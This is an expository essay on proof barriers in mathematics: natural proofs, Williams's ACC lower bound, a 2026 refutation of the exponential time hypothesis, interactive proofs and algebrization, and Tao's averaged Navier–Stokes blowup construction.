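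The theorem needs only a generator with security 2^(k^ε) for some fixed ε above zero, so the exponent 0.5 isn't essential. If ε were 0.1, for example, seeds of n^11 bits would resist attacks of time 2^(n^1.1), and n^11 is still a polynomial. Razborov and Rudich cite a generator based on the discrete logarithm (the problem of recovering an exponent in modular arithmetic), and researchers believe its ε is about 1/3. A natural proof that some function needs more than polynomial-size circuits would therefore give surprisingly fast methods for computing discrete logarithms and factoring. Razborov and Rudich call natural proofs of strong lower bounds "almost self-defeating", since proving one problem hard would show that another is much easier than researchers thought.

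### Weaker circuits and unconditional versions

The theorem also restricts proofs about much weaker circuits if those circuits can compute pseudorandom functions. Arora and Barak note that candidate pseudorandom functions exist even in TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits with threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. So natural proofs probably can't separate even TC0 from P. A reader of Lipton's post gave a version for polynomial lower bounds. If circuits of size k^c can compute a generator with security 2^(k^ε), no natural proof gives a lower bound above n^e for any e greater than 1 + c/ε. With c = 2 and ε = 0.5, natural proofs cannot prove lower bounds above about n^5. Avi Wigderson suggested that the true limit might be just above linear size, but the reader could not see how to prove it.

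Two of Razborov and Rudich's results need no cryptographic assumption. The first uses the parity lower bound to show a limit of the method that proved it. Noam Nisan used that bound to build a generator of functions that constant-depth (AC0) circuits cannot distinguish from random ones, but that constant-depth circuits with parity gates can compute. A property that AC0 circuits can check, such as the one in the parity proof, therefore cannot be used to prove lower bounds for constant-depth circuits with parity gates. Razborov and Smolensky had to use a more complicated property for those bounds, one based on the rank of a matrix, which AC0 circuits cannot calculate.

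The second result, which came from an observation by Wigderson, is that no natural proof can show that the discrete logarithm needs exponential-size circuits. If it does need them, it can be used to build a pseudorandom generator secure enough to rule out such a proof, and if it doesn't, the claim is false and so has no proof. The argument works because discrete logarithms are hard on average whenever they are hard in the worst case, which nobody knows to be true of satisfiability.

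### Proofs that are not natural

Shannon's counting argument is the simplest proof that appears not to be natural. It uses the property "this function needs more than n^(log n) gates", which is large and useful. If strong pseudorandom functions exist, neither this property nor any large property contained in it can be constructive. This has not helped anyone prove P ≠ NP, because counting does not identify a particular hard function.

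In the 2007 draft, Arora gave his personal view and suggested looking for other non-constructive properties. He did not expect to avoid largeness, because he expected any lower bound for a problem like finding cliques to apply to random functions too. His example was László Lovász's work on Kneser graphs, whose vertices are sets of a fixed size and whose edges join disjoint sets. Lovász used a fixed-point theorem from topology to determine how many colors these graphs need if neighboring vertices must have different colors. The general method behind his proof gives an algorithm that needs polynomial memory and may take exponential time in the size of the graph, so it is not constructive in Razborov and Rudich's sense. But Kneser graphs are so symmetrical that the argument for them is fairly simple, which shows that a property can be very hard to check in general and still be easy to prove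 for one well-chosen object.

Razborov was more pessimistic. He observed that existing lower-bound proofs use only weak theories of arithmetic, and conjectured that any lower-bound proof in such a theory must be natural. Arora replied that topological arguments like Lovász's don't seem to fit into those theories. The reply is fair, but Lovász's theorem is about coloring graphs, and the analogy doesn't provide a property that would work for circuits.

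Proofs about monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, avoid the barrier for another reason. They use constructive properties, but a random function is not monotone, and nobody has found a workable definition of a random monotone function. Lipton proposed using monotone proofs to get lower bounds for general circuits. From any function f of n bits, he constructs a monotone function of 2n bits whose extra inputs represent the negated variables. The smallest monotone circuit for the new function is at least as large as the smallest ordinary circuit for f, and at most 4n gates larger. A strong enough monotone lower bound would therefore give almost the same bound for f.

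Lipton did not know whether this avoids the natural proofs barrier. It does not do so automatically, because any property of the new function is indirectly a property of f. If random functions f usually have that property and an algorithm can check it in time 2^O(n), the proof is still natural.

### Williams's lower bound from a faster algorithm

The main example of a strong circuit lower bound that avoids naturalness is Williams's theorem, first published in 2011, that ACC circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP. ACC, also called ACC0, is the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits that may include MOD m gates for any fixed m. A MOD m gate outputs 1 when m divides the sum of its inputs. Smolensky's method works when m is prime, but no known method handled composite numbers such as 6. Before Williams, nobody could rule out that polynomial-size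 circuits made only of MOD 6 gates, three layers deep, could solve every problem in NEXP.

Most of the work in Williams's proof is designing an algorithm for ACC satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given ACC circuit output 1. Exhaustive search tries all 2^n inputs. Williams instead rewrites the circuit as a single symmetric gate (one whose output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1) fed by a layer of AND gates, then evaluates the new circuit on many inputs at once. This takes about 2^(n - n^δ) time, where δ > 0 depends on the original circuit's depth.

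The lower bound then follows by contradiction. Suppose every NEXP problem has small ACC circuits, and take any problem whose solutions a machine can guess and check in time 2^n.

1. Translate an instance of the problem into a 3SAT formula. The formula is exponentially long, but a small circuit can compute any of its clauses on request.
2. If NEXP has small circuits, then every satisfiable formula of this kind has a satisfying assignment that another small circuit can compute, one variable at a time. Under the assumption, both circuits can be ACC circuits.
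3. Guess the circuit for the assignment, and combine the two circuits into one that searches for a clause that the assignment fails to satisfy.
4. Use the fast satisfiability algorithm to check that there is no such clause. This takes noticeably less than 2^n steps.

So a machine that can guess would solve every problem of this kind in noticeably less than 2^n steps. The nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem rules this out. The proof therefore ends in a diagonalization, and its lower bound applies to a problem chosen for its place in that hierarchy. The proof does not seem to give a property that random functions share.

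It was unclear whether the natural proofs barrier applied to ACC at all. Aaronson pointed out in a comment on his post *State of circuit lower bounds now slightly less humiliating* that nobody had a good candidate for a pseudorandom function in ACC. He added that if one exists, Williams's proof does get around the barrier, as time hierarchy theorems always had. I would count Williams's proof as non-natural, but I leave open whether a natural proof could establish the same theorem.

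Only the satisfiability algorithm depends on special features of ACC. Williams showed that if an algorithm could decide satisfiability for general circuits of every polynomial size in time 2^n/n^k, for a sufficiently large constant k, then NEXP would not have polynomial-size circuits. According to *Progress on the Frontier* (2018), Cody Murray and Williams later strengthened the ACC result by replacing NEXP with nondeterministic quasi-polynomial time, where the running time is 2 raised to a fixed power of log n. This class is much smaller than NEXP but still larger than NP.

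### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The natural proofs barrier rests on an unproved belief that certain problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted another such belief, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) about 3SAT, with an algorithm that also counts satisfying assignments and works for clauses of any fixed length. OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

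Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of the algorithm with a small example. Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both "x1 or x2" and "x2 or x3". Because the clauses share x2, one cannot count solutions for each separately and multiply. Dias and Lima replace x2 in the second clause with (1 - T)x2 + Tx3 and treat the clauses as polynomials. At T = 0 nothing has changed. At T = 1 the second clause depends only on x3, so the problem splits in two and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the count is 5 - 2T, so its value and slope at T = 1 are enough to recover the correct answer, 5, at T = 0. For larger formulas, the algorithm calculates the values and rates of change of a similar polynomial at several points where the formula nearly splits into small groups.

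Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search, and so saves no time, whenever there are fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Dias and Lima also proved a barrier for the version in their example. On random 3SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, that version almost always takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some positive c, whatever substitutions one chooses. The refutation includes other versions that this barrier does not cover.

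The natural proofs barrier needs only a generator that resists attacks of time 2^(k^ε) for some positive ε, not the exponential time hypothesis. The new algorithm is far slower than such an attack. If its exponent is exactly n log log n/√(log n), with natural logarithms, then for n = 10^100 it is about 0.36n, or 3.6 × 10^99, whereas √n, the exponent for ε = 1/2, is 10^50.

Using the algorithm against a generator would be harder still. An attacker would write a formula that is satisfiable if some seed produces the observed output. The usual translation adds a variable for every gate, so a generator with k^2 gates gives a formula with at least k^2 variables. For large k, the new algorithm would take far longer on this formula than trying all 2^k seeds. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that the algorithm likewise gives nothing new for NP problems such as Subset Sum and Traveling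 Salesman. He writes that solving every NP problem in subexponential time would require solving 3SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. An algorithm that fast would also break every pseudorandom generator badly enough to remove the natural proofs barrier.

Other hardness conjectures about satisfiability have survived. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend returning to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, that no algorithm solves satisfiability on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1-ε)), for any positive ε. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) confirms that the new algorithms do not save a fixed power in the exponent, so they are consistent with this hypothesis. Even if it failed, the barrier could still hold, because an exponent of n^0.9 or n^0.1 would still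 allow secure generators. But neither hypothesis would be enough to establish the barrier, because they imply only that some formulas are hard, whereas a generator has to be secure for typical seeds.

The refutation is still a reason for some caution. The exponential time hypothesis had gone unrefuted for 27 years, and people also believe in strong pseudorandom generators largely because attempts to break them have failed. But the new algorithm is not an attack on any of these generators, so it is weak evidence against the barrier.

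The algorithm also doesn't lead directly to new lower bounds through Williams's method. Converting a circuit into a 3SAT formula adds about one variable per gate, so the new algorithm beats exhaustive search only when the circuit has little more than a constant number of gates per input. Williams's theorem about general circuits requires beating exhaustive search for circuits of every polynomial size.

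## Algebrization: why algebraic methods also fall short

Diagonalization avoids the natural proofs barrier, but a proof that uses only diagonalization and simulation still relativizes. To get past both barriers, a proof needs a step that fails when every machine has an oracle. Around 1990, complexity theorists found a powerful step of this kind while studying what a prover can establish by answering a verifier's questions.

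### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, an all-powerful prover exchanges messages with a polynomial-time verifier, which can toss coins and does not trust the prover. More exactly, a decision problem is in IP if some verifier meets two conditions. When the right answer is yes, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 2/3. When it is no, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange with fresh coin tosses makes errors as rare as one likes. (Proposals for debate between AI systems put a human judge in the verifier's place.)

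Kolokolova gives the example of proving that two networks are different, even after relabelling their nodes. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same apart from labels, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Without the coin tosses, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole exchange in advance, so the problem would be in NP.

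A machine with polynomial memory can work through every possible exchange and find the prover's best answers, so PSPACE contains IP, but IP seemed much smaller. In 1988 Fortnow and Michael Sipser built an oracle for which some coNP problem has no interactive proof, and they conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. The conjecture was wrong, and Fortnow later described how much its refutation surprised the field.

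### Turning formulas into polynomials

The new technique was arithmetization, which replaces a logical formula with a polynomial. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial gives the same answers as the formula when every variable is 0 or 1. But one can also evaluate it at other numbers, such as x = 6, where the formula has no meaning, and these extra values are very useful for checking claims about the formula.

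For example, "x1 or not x2" becomes p(x1, x2) = 1 − x2 + x1x2. Its values on the four possible assignments add up to 3, the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. With 100 variables the sum would have 2^100 terms, far too many for the verifier to add. The sum-check protocol, due to Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, lets a prover convince the verifier of the total anyway. The prover and verifier do their arithmetic modulo a prime larger than the number of assignments, such as 101 for the two-variable formula.

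1. The prover claims that the total is 3 and sends the polynomial p1(x1) = p(x1, 0) + p(x1, 1), which is 1 + x1.
2. The verifier checks that p1(0) + p1(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. It then sends the prover a random number from 0 to 100, say 6. The prover now has to justify the value p1(6) = 7.
3. The prover sends p2(x2) = p(6, x2), which is 1 + 5x2. The verifier checks that p2(0) + p2(1) = 1 + 6 = 7.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and calculates p2(4) = 21. It then evaluates the original polynomial, finds that p(6, 4) = 1 − 4 + 24 = 21, and accepts.

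Now suppose the prover claims that there are 4 satisfying assignments. The true p1 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 1 + 2x1. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so the chance that the verifier's random number picks that point is at most 1/101. If the number is 6, the prover has to defend the value 13 when the true value is 7. To do that, it has to send another false line, which again agrees with the true line at the verifier's next random number with probability at most 1/101. If the lines disagree at both random numbers, the last check fails. The verifier therefore accepts a false count with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

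With n variables, degree at most d in each, and a prime q, the error is at most nd/q. For 100 variables, degree 20 and a prime above 2^100, that is less than one in 10^26. The verifier reads 100 polynomials with at most 21 coefficients each. A prover can also show that a formula has no satisfying assignments by using the protocol to prove that the count is 0, so every problem in coNP has an interactive proof.

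In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the method to TQBF, the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. "There is a y" becomes a sum over y = 0 and y = 1, and "for every x" becomes a product over x = 0 and x = 1. Each product can double the degree, so after 100 of them the prover might have to send polynomials with about 2^100 coefficients. To prevent this, the protocol repeatedly replaces a polynomial p(x) with x·p(1) + (1 − x)·p(0), which has the same values at 0 and 1 but degree at most 1 in x. The verifier can then check the truth of any quantified formula, so IP = PSPACE.

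### Why the proof does not relativize

Fortnow and Sipser had already found an oracle relative to which this theorem fails, so it could not have a relativizing proof. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that the theorem fails relative to almost every oracle.

The slides *Algebrization* (Comer and Duve, 2023) show that when the machines have an oracle A, the protocol fails at the verifier's final check. The formulas must include gates that test whether a string belongs to A. Arithmetization replaces each of these gates with a low-degree extension of A, a low-degree polynomial over a larger number system that agrees with A on zeros and ones. The prover can calculate with this polynomial, and the rounds of the protocol work as before. But at the end the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at random numbers such as 6 and 4, and the oracle accepts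 only zeros and ones.

For a gate with two inputs, the verifier could get around this with four queries. The simplest extension, called multilinear because its degree in each variable is at most 1, is A(0,0)(1 − x)(1 − y) + A(0,1)(1 − x)y + A(1,0)x(1 − y) + A(1,1)xy. For a gate with 100 inputs, the corresponding formula has 2^100 terms.

Researchers then combined arithmetization with diagonalization. MA is the version of NP in which the checking procedure may toss coins, and MA-EXP is its exponential-time counterpart. In 1998 Harry Buhrman, Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf proved that some problem in MA-EXP has no polynomial-size circuits. The argument is by contradiction:

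1. If every problem in MA-EXP had polynomial-size circuits, there would be such circuits for counting satisfying assignments.
2. A prover could send one of these circuits to the verifier, who would run the sum-check protocol with the circuit answering in the prover's place. The protocol would expose a faulty circuit, so counting problems would be in MA.
3. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, counting is enough to solve every problem of the form "is there an x such that for every y...?". These problems would then be in MA, and their exponential-time versions in MA-EXP.
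4. Ravi Kannan had already shown by diagonalization that some of those exponential-time problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

This proof avoids both the relativization and natural proofs barriers. As far as anyone knows, MA-EXP is only slightly more powerful than NEXP, so it was reasonable to hope that the same methods would soon extend to NEXP, or even prove P ≠ NP.

### The definition of algebrization

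In *Algebrization* (2008), Aaronson and Wigderson showed that algebraic methods also fall short. They strengthened the oracle just enough to repair the last step of the IP = PSPACE proof. For an oracle A, let Ã be a collection of low-degree extensions of A, one for each input length and finite field, with a fixed limit on the degree in each variable. A machine with access to Ã can evaluate these polynomials at any point, including the points with only 0 and 1 as coordinates, where they agree with A. It can therefore do everything a machine with access to A can do.

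- An inclusion "C is contained in D" algebrizes if, for every A and Ã, C^A is contained in D^Ã.
- A separation "C is not contained in D" algebrizes if, for every A and Ã, C^Ã is not contained in D^A.

Both definitions give the extension only to the class where it makes the statement easier to satisfy, so every relativizing result also algebrizes. Another reason Aaronson and Wigderson treated the two classes differently is that they did not know how to prove IP = PSPACE when the PSPACE machines also had Ã.

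Under this definition, the proof that IP = PSPACE algebrizes is short. The containment of IP in PSPACE relativizes. To show that PSPACE is contained in IP, the prover and verifier run Shamir's protocol on formulas with A gates, and the verifier queries Ã when it needs a value at a random point. The PSPACE machines may query A only on strings of polynomial length. The lower bound for MA-EXP also algebrizes, because the sum-check protocol is its only non-relativizing ingredient.

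### P versus NP with an algebraic oracle

An algebrizing proof of P ≠ NP would show that P^A does not contain NP^Ã for any oracle A and extension Ã. But suppose A is TQBF, as in the 1975 construction, and Ã is its multilinear extension. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund observed that a machine with polynomial memory can compute this extension, so NP^Ã is contained in PSPACE. Since P^A equals PSPACE, P^A contains NP^Ã, and no proof of P ≠ NP can algebrize.

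Ruling out an algebrizing proof of P = NP takes more work, because it requires an A and Ã for which NP^A is not contained in P^Ã. The test problem is again whether A contains any string of length n. An algorithm can now look for clues by evaluating polynomials away from zeros and ones. Aaronson and Wigderson answer 0 to all of its queries and then show that a nonempty oracle could have given the same answers:

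1. A multilinear polynomial in n variables can have any values at the 2^n points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and those values determine it everywhere else. Requiring it to be 0 at t queried points gives t linear equations. Some polynomial m satisfies them and equals 1 at no fewer than 2^n − t of the zero-one points.
2. At the other zero-one points m may have values such as 1/2, so it might not be the extension of any oracle.
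3. To fix this, choose a zero-one point w where m is 1, and multiply m by the multilinear polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other zero-one point. The product is still 0 at every queried point. It has degree at most 2 in each variable, and it extends the oracle that contains only w.

Suppose n = 2 and the algorithm queries only the point (2, 3). The polynomial m = (1 + x + y − xy)/2 is 0 at that point, 1/2 at (0, 0), and 1 at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying m by xy gives a polynomial that is 0 at (2, 3), 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three zero-one points. The polynomial that is 0 everywhere has the same value at (2, 3), so the algorithm can't distinguish the two.

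The algorithm therefore needs 2^n queries to establish that A is empty, just as it would with an ordinary oracle. A stage-by-stage construction like the one for the 1975 oracle B then makes every polynomial-time machine fail. No algebrizing proof can prove either P = NP or P ≠ NP.

This argument depends on allowing degree 2. Ali Juma, Valentine Kabanets, Charles Rackoff and Amir Shpilka had noticed that one query to a multilinear extension, at the point where every coordinate is 1/2, gives the average of A over all the zero-one points. In a large enough field, that average shows whether A is empty.

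For multilinear extensions, Aaronson and Wigderson used a different problem, which is to decide whether the two halves of A's truth table have a 1 in the same position. Suppose Alice holds one half and Bob holds the other. Any value of the extension is the sum of a number Alice can calculate and a number Bob can calculate, so they can simulate each query with a short message. Other researchers had proved that Alice and Bob must exchange a number of bits proportional to 2^n to solve the problem. An algorithm that queries the extension must therefore make almost that many queries, even if it can toss coins.

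Their other oracles show that algebrizing techniques cannot prove that NEXP lacks polynomial-size circuits, or that NP needs circuits of more than linear size. These limits closely match the known results. Rahul Santhanam had proved, for every fixed k, that a variant of MA does not have circuits of size n^k, and his proof algebrizes. Standard conjectures imply that MA = NP, but nobody could prove a similar bound for NP.

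Arithmetization avoided the first barrier by using a property that most oracles lack. Aaronson and Wigderson then gave the oracles enough of that property for the known proofs to work, and found that P still equals NP with some of these oracles and not with others. When a new technique avoids a barrier, one can try to extend the barrier in this way, but some techniques, such as local checkability, leave too few counter-models to do so.

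### Objections and repairs

Impagliazzo and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that several algebrizing statements might together imply one that does not algebrize. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach give the example of the statement that NEXP lacks polynomial-size circuits, which does not algebrize. Someone might still prove it by finding a class C and showing, with algebrizing arguments, that NEXP contains C and that C lacks polynomial-size circuits. The definition does not exclude this because C gets the oracle A in the first statement and the extension Ã in the second, so the oracle versions of the two statements do not together imply an oracle version of the conclusion.

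This is a serious problem for a barrier because researchers normally prove theorems by combining earlier ones. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach also object that the definition covers only inclusions and separations. Researchers therefore have no general way to check whether a draft argument of another form algebrizes.

Impagliazzo and colleagues added an axiom called Arithmetic Checkability to the 1992 axioms for relativizing proofs. Under this axiom, every problem in NP has a checking procedure made of easily computed low-degree polynomials, with any nonzero output meaning "accept". Ordinary NP satisfies the axiom, by arithmetization, and so do some arbitrarily powerful oracles that Fortnow had constructed in 1994. He started with any set of strings, added the values of its multilinear extension, and kept repeating this step on the result, so that each oracle encodes its own extension.

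A proof from these axioms can use anything already proved from them, so the problem of combining results disappears. The axioms are strong enough to prove IP = PSPACE and the lower bound for MA-EXP, but not to settle P versus NP. They are also too weak to prove NEXP = MIP, a known theorem about interactive proofs with several provers, even though its usual proof is algebraic. According to Aydınlıoğlu and Bach, this approach does not recover the barrier to proving circuit lower bounds for NEXP.

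Aydınlıoğlu and Bach's 2016 repair gives both sides the same oracle but allows only affine oracles, which encode the multilinear extension of some set of strings over fields of size 2^k. A statement relativizes affinely if one can prove it for every affine oracle. This definition applies to statements of any form, and one can freely combine results that satisfy it.

They found affinely relativizing proofs of all the theorems Aaronson and Wigderson had classed as algebrizing, although they had to reinterpret NEXP = MIP slightly. They also showed that no such proof exists for any of the statements about classical computation that Aaronson and Wigderson had shown not to algebrize. The statement about NEXP is one of these, so the trick with the class C cannot work if both of its steps relativize affinely. The new definition does not cover the PCP theorem, by which a verifier can check a suitably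 written proof by reading only a few of its bits. For P versus NP, both repairs give the same result as the original definition, so that barrier does not depend on treating the two sides unequally.

### Recent work

Hirahara, Lu and Ren (2023), in *Bounded Relativization*, observe that algebrization never became as popular as relativization, perhaps because its oracles are harder to construct. They propose instead using only ordinary oracles that a machine with polynomial memory can compute. IP = PSPACE holds relative to all of these oracles because they give a PSPACE machine no extra power.

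Hirahara and colleagues then construct oracles in EXPH, a class that contains PSPACE and NEXP, for which various conjectures fail. If PSPACE equaled EXPH, these oracles would be among the allowed ones. So any proof of such a conjecture that works for all the allowed oracles would also show that PSPACE and EXPH differ, which is a major open problem. They acknowledge that this does not explain why that problem is so hard.

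In *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, Chen, Hu and Ren (2025) report that every superpolynomial lower bound they know of for general circuits algebrizes. (This excludes Williams's theorem about ACC, which concerns a restricted type of circuit.) They derive new barriers from a communication problem in which Alice and Bob each hold a list of n-bit strings and must name a string that is not the exclusive-or of any string on her list and any string on his.

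If they only had to name a string missing from both lists, they could find one quickly by binary search, comparing how many listed strings come before various points in alphabetical order. For the exclusive-or version, a random guess is usually right, but Chen and colleagues proved that very long messages are needed to err much less often than random guessing does. They converted this and related results into oracles.

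The 1998 result of Buhrman and his colleagues shows only that some MA-EXP problem is hard for infinitely many input lengths. Chen and colleagues use one oracle to show that, for a slightly broader version of the class, no algebrizing proof can extend this to all sufficiently large lengths. The 1998 method also works only up to about half-exponential size, meaning a function that gives roughly 2^n when applied twice. With another oracle, they show that algebrizing techniques cannot prove a larger bound for a natural subclass that includes the hard problem from the 1998 proof. It is still open whether these techniques can do so for MA-EXP as a whole.

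## Tao's averaged Navier–Stokes equation and the blowup proof of 2026

P versus NP is still open, so nobody can compare its barriers with the answer. But the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, now has an answer. Tao (2014), in *Finite Time Blowup for an Averaged Three-Dimensional Navier-Stokes Equation*, proved that one common type of argument could not show that the equations never break down. In September 2026, a proof showed that they can break down with an external force, and in November another showed that they can do so without one.

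### The equation and the prize problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe an incompressible fluid, such as water, through its velocity u(x, t) at each point x and time t:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. It includes the term (u·∇)u because a parcel's velocity changes as it moves to places where the flow is faster or slower. The right side lists what accelerates the parcel. Friction, νΔu, where ν is the fluid's viscosity, evens out differences in velocity between neighboring parcels. Differences in the pressure p push fluid toward lower pressure, and f is an external force such as gravity. The condition div u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. Most of the difficulty comes from (u·∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change in space.

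If the initial velocity is smooth and decays at large distances, a smooth solution exists for at least a short time. Global regularity is the claim that this solution stays smooth forever. If it doesn't, the velocity grows without bound as time approaches some finite value, which mathematicians call blowup.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four alternatives, which Fefferman (2022) sets out in the official problem statement, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*. Alternatives A and B are global regularity without an external force, in infinite space and in a space that repeats periodically. Alternatives C and D are breakdown in the same two settings, but the solver may choose a smooth force as well as the initial velocity. A and C would therefore both be true if flows in infinite space could blow up only with a force.

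Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved global regularity in two dimensions. In three dimensions, mathematicians could prove it only in special cases, such as when the initial velocity is small.

### Why the energy gives too little control

Suppose there is no external force, and choose units in which ν = 1. If we multiply the equation by u and integrate over all of space, the pressure and (u·∇)u contribute nothing, because they only move energy from place to place. What remains is the energy identity:

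½∫|u(x, T)|² dx + ∫₀ᵀ∫|∇u|² dx dt = ½∫|u(x, 0)|² dx.

The kinetic energy at time T, plus the energy that friction has removed by then, equals the initial kinetic energy. Tao wrote in a 2014 blog post about the paper that this identity and its consequences are essentially the only known bounds that apply to large initial velocities over any length of time.

This bound becomes weaker at smaller scales. If u(x, t) is a solution, then so is λu(λx, λ²t) for any λ > 0, because the change multiplies every term of the equation by λ³. With λ = 10, the new flow is ten times smaller and ten times faster, and everything in it happens a hundred times sooner. In n dimensions its energy is

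½∫|λu(λx)|² dx = λ^(2−n) · ½∫|u(y)|² dy,

since squaring the velocity gives a factor of λ² and shrinking the flow divides its volume by λ^n. In two dimensions the energy is unchanged. In three dimensions it is multiplied by 1/λ, so a vortex a thousand times smaller and a thousand times faster has only a thousandth of the energy. A limit on the total energy therefore can't stop a three-dimensional flow from concentrating into ever smaller and faster vortices. Equations like this, whose controlled quantities give weaker control at finer scales, are called supercritical.

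Friction doesn't obviously prevent this either. A three-dimensional vortex of width ℓ that contains a fixed amount of energy has a speed of about ℓ^(−3/2), so fluid crosses it in a time of about ℓ^(5/2). Friction slows it down in a time of about ℓ². When ℓ is 1/100, the crossing time is 1/100,000 and the friction time is 1/10,000, so the flow can rearrange itself ten times before friction has much effect. In two dimensions both times are about ℓ².

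With strong enough friction, the equation would no longer be supercritical. Suppose we replace Δu by −(−Δ)^α u, so that waves of wavenumber k decay at a rate of k^(2α) instead of k². The true equation has α = 1. The same rescaling calculation now multiplies the energy by λ^(4α−5), so the equation stops being supercritical at α = 5/4. Mathematicians have proved global regularity for every α ≥ 5/4.

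### Averaging the nonlinear term

Scaling calculations like these had long convinced experts that the energy identity and the usual estimates could not prove global regularity by themselves. But the calculations were not a proof, and people still tried this approach from time to time. Tao gave a proof in a paper published in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* in 2016.

With the pressure eliminated and no external force, the Navier–Stokes equation is ∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u, u), where B takes two flows and produces a third. The energy identity holds because the integral of B(u, u)·u over all of space is zero. The approach Tao wanted to rule out uses nothing about B except this cancellation and upper bounds on the size of B(u, v), given the sizes of u, v and their derivatives.

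Tao replaced B with an averaged operator B̃, which works as follows:

1. Rotate u and v by random angles, stretch or shrink them by random factors between fixed limits, and pass each through a random filter.
2. Apply B to the results.
3. Filter, rotate and rescale the output at random.
4. Average over all the random choices.

The filters are Fourier multipliers of order zero, which split a flow into waves and multiply each wave by a bounded number that varies smoothly with the wave's direction and length. Neither the filters nor the rotations and rescalings can increase the standard measures of a flow's size by more than a constant factor. Every standard upper bound on B therefore holds for B̃ too, perhaps with a larger constant. Averaging does not automatically preserve the cancellation behind the energy identity, so Tao had to choose random operations that preserve it.

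He then proved that, for some B̃ with this cancellation, the averaged equation blows up in finite time from some smooth, rapidly decaying initial velocity. Earlier researchers had found blowup in similar equations without an energy identity, and in simplified models that had an energy identity but were set in five or more dimensions. As far as Tao knew, nobody had shown blowup in three dimensions for an equation of this type with an energy identity.

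### Why the cascade needs a delay

Tao's design began with a simplified model by Nets Katz and Nataša Pavlović that has one variable X_n for the part of the flow with width 2^(−n). The energy at that scale is ½X_n². With numbers chosen to match three dimensions, the model is

dX_n/dt = −4^n X_n + λ^(n−1) X_(n−1)² − λ^n X_n X_(n+1), where λ = 2^(5/2), or about 5.7.

The 4^n term is friction. The other two terms bring energy in from the next larger scale and pass it to the next smaller one. Multiplying the equation by X_n shows that energy passes from scale n to scale n + 1 at the rate λ^n X_n² X_(n+1). At n = 20, the friction coefficient is about 10^12, while the transfer coefficient is about 10^15. If the energy stayed together as it moved to finer scales, it would move much faster than friction could dissipate it.

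The energy spreads out across scales. As soon as some energy reaches scale n + 1, part of it moves on to scale n + 2. Scale n empties at a rate proportional to X_(n+1), so this early leak slows the transfer from scale n by lowering X_(n+1). Most of the energy stays at the larger scales until friction removes it. Tao cites a proof that this model never blows up if its variables all start at zero or above.

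Each transfer therefore has to finish before the next one starts. One could force this by letting only one pair of neighboring scales interact at a time, on a preset schedule. Tao shows that blowup then follows, but the counter-model is weak because the equation changes abruptly infinitely many times before the blowup. He wanted an equation with fixed rules whose dynamics would produce the switching.

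To do this, he used four variables at each scale and connected them like parts of an electrical circuit. The circuit has three types of "quadratic gates". A pump moves energy from one variable to another, an amplifier uses one variable to make another grow exponentially, and a rotor uses one variable to rotate energy between two others.

Exponential growth can produce a long delay followed by a sudden change. For example, a variable that starts at e^(−100) and grows at a constant exponential rate stays below 0.01 for 95% of the time it takes to reach 1. In a circuit, such a variable has almost no effect for most of that time and then quickly has a large one. In Tao's circuit, energy that arrives at a scale stays there until after the previous transfer is complete, and then moves to the next scale almost all at once.

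The result resembles a machine that builds a smaller, faster copy of itself and then erases itself. If each copy were half as wide as the last, it would run about 5.7 times as fast. If the first step took one second, infinitely many steps would take 1/(1 − 2^(−5/2)), or about 1.21, seconds. Tao's copies shrink by a factor only slightly greater than 1, but their running times also add up to a finite total. If the first machine is small enough, friction acts too slowly to stop the process.

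Finally, Tao turned the circuit back into an equation for a flow in three-dimensional space. Each variable becomes the strength of a localized pattern of motion. He proved that every system of interactions of this kind is an average of B. Roughly, the random rotations spread out B's interactions between waves, and the filters keep only the useful ones. Tao acknowledges that the equation is "rather artificial", but that does not weaken the barrier.

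### What the barrier excludes

The barrier rules out every proof of global regularity that would work equally well with B̃ in place of B. This covers any proof that uses only the general form of the equation, the energy identity and upper bounds on B in the standard function spaces. Adding the conservation of momentum, angular momentum, total vorticity (local rotation) and helicity (how vortex lines twist and link) wouldn't help, because Tao can make the frictionless version of the averaged equation also conserve them. A few bounds in extreme function spaces might not hold for B̃, but those spaces rarely appear in work on the problem because B behaves badly in them too.

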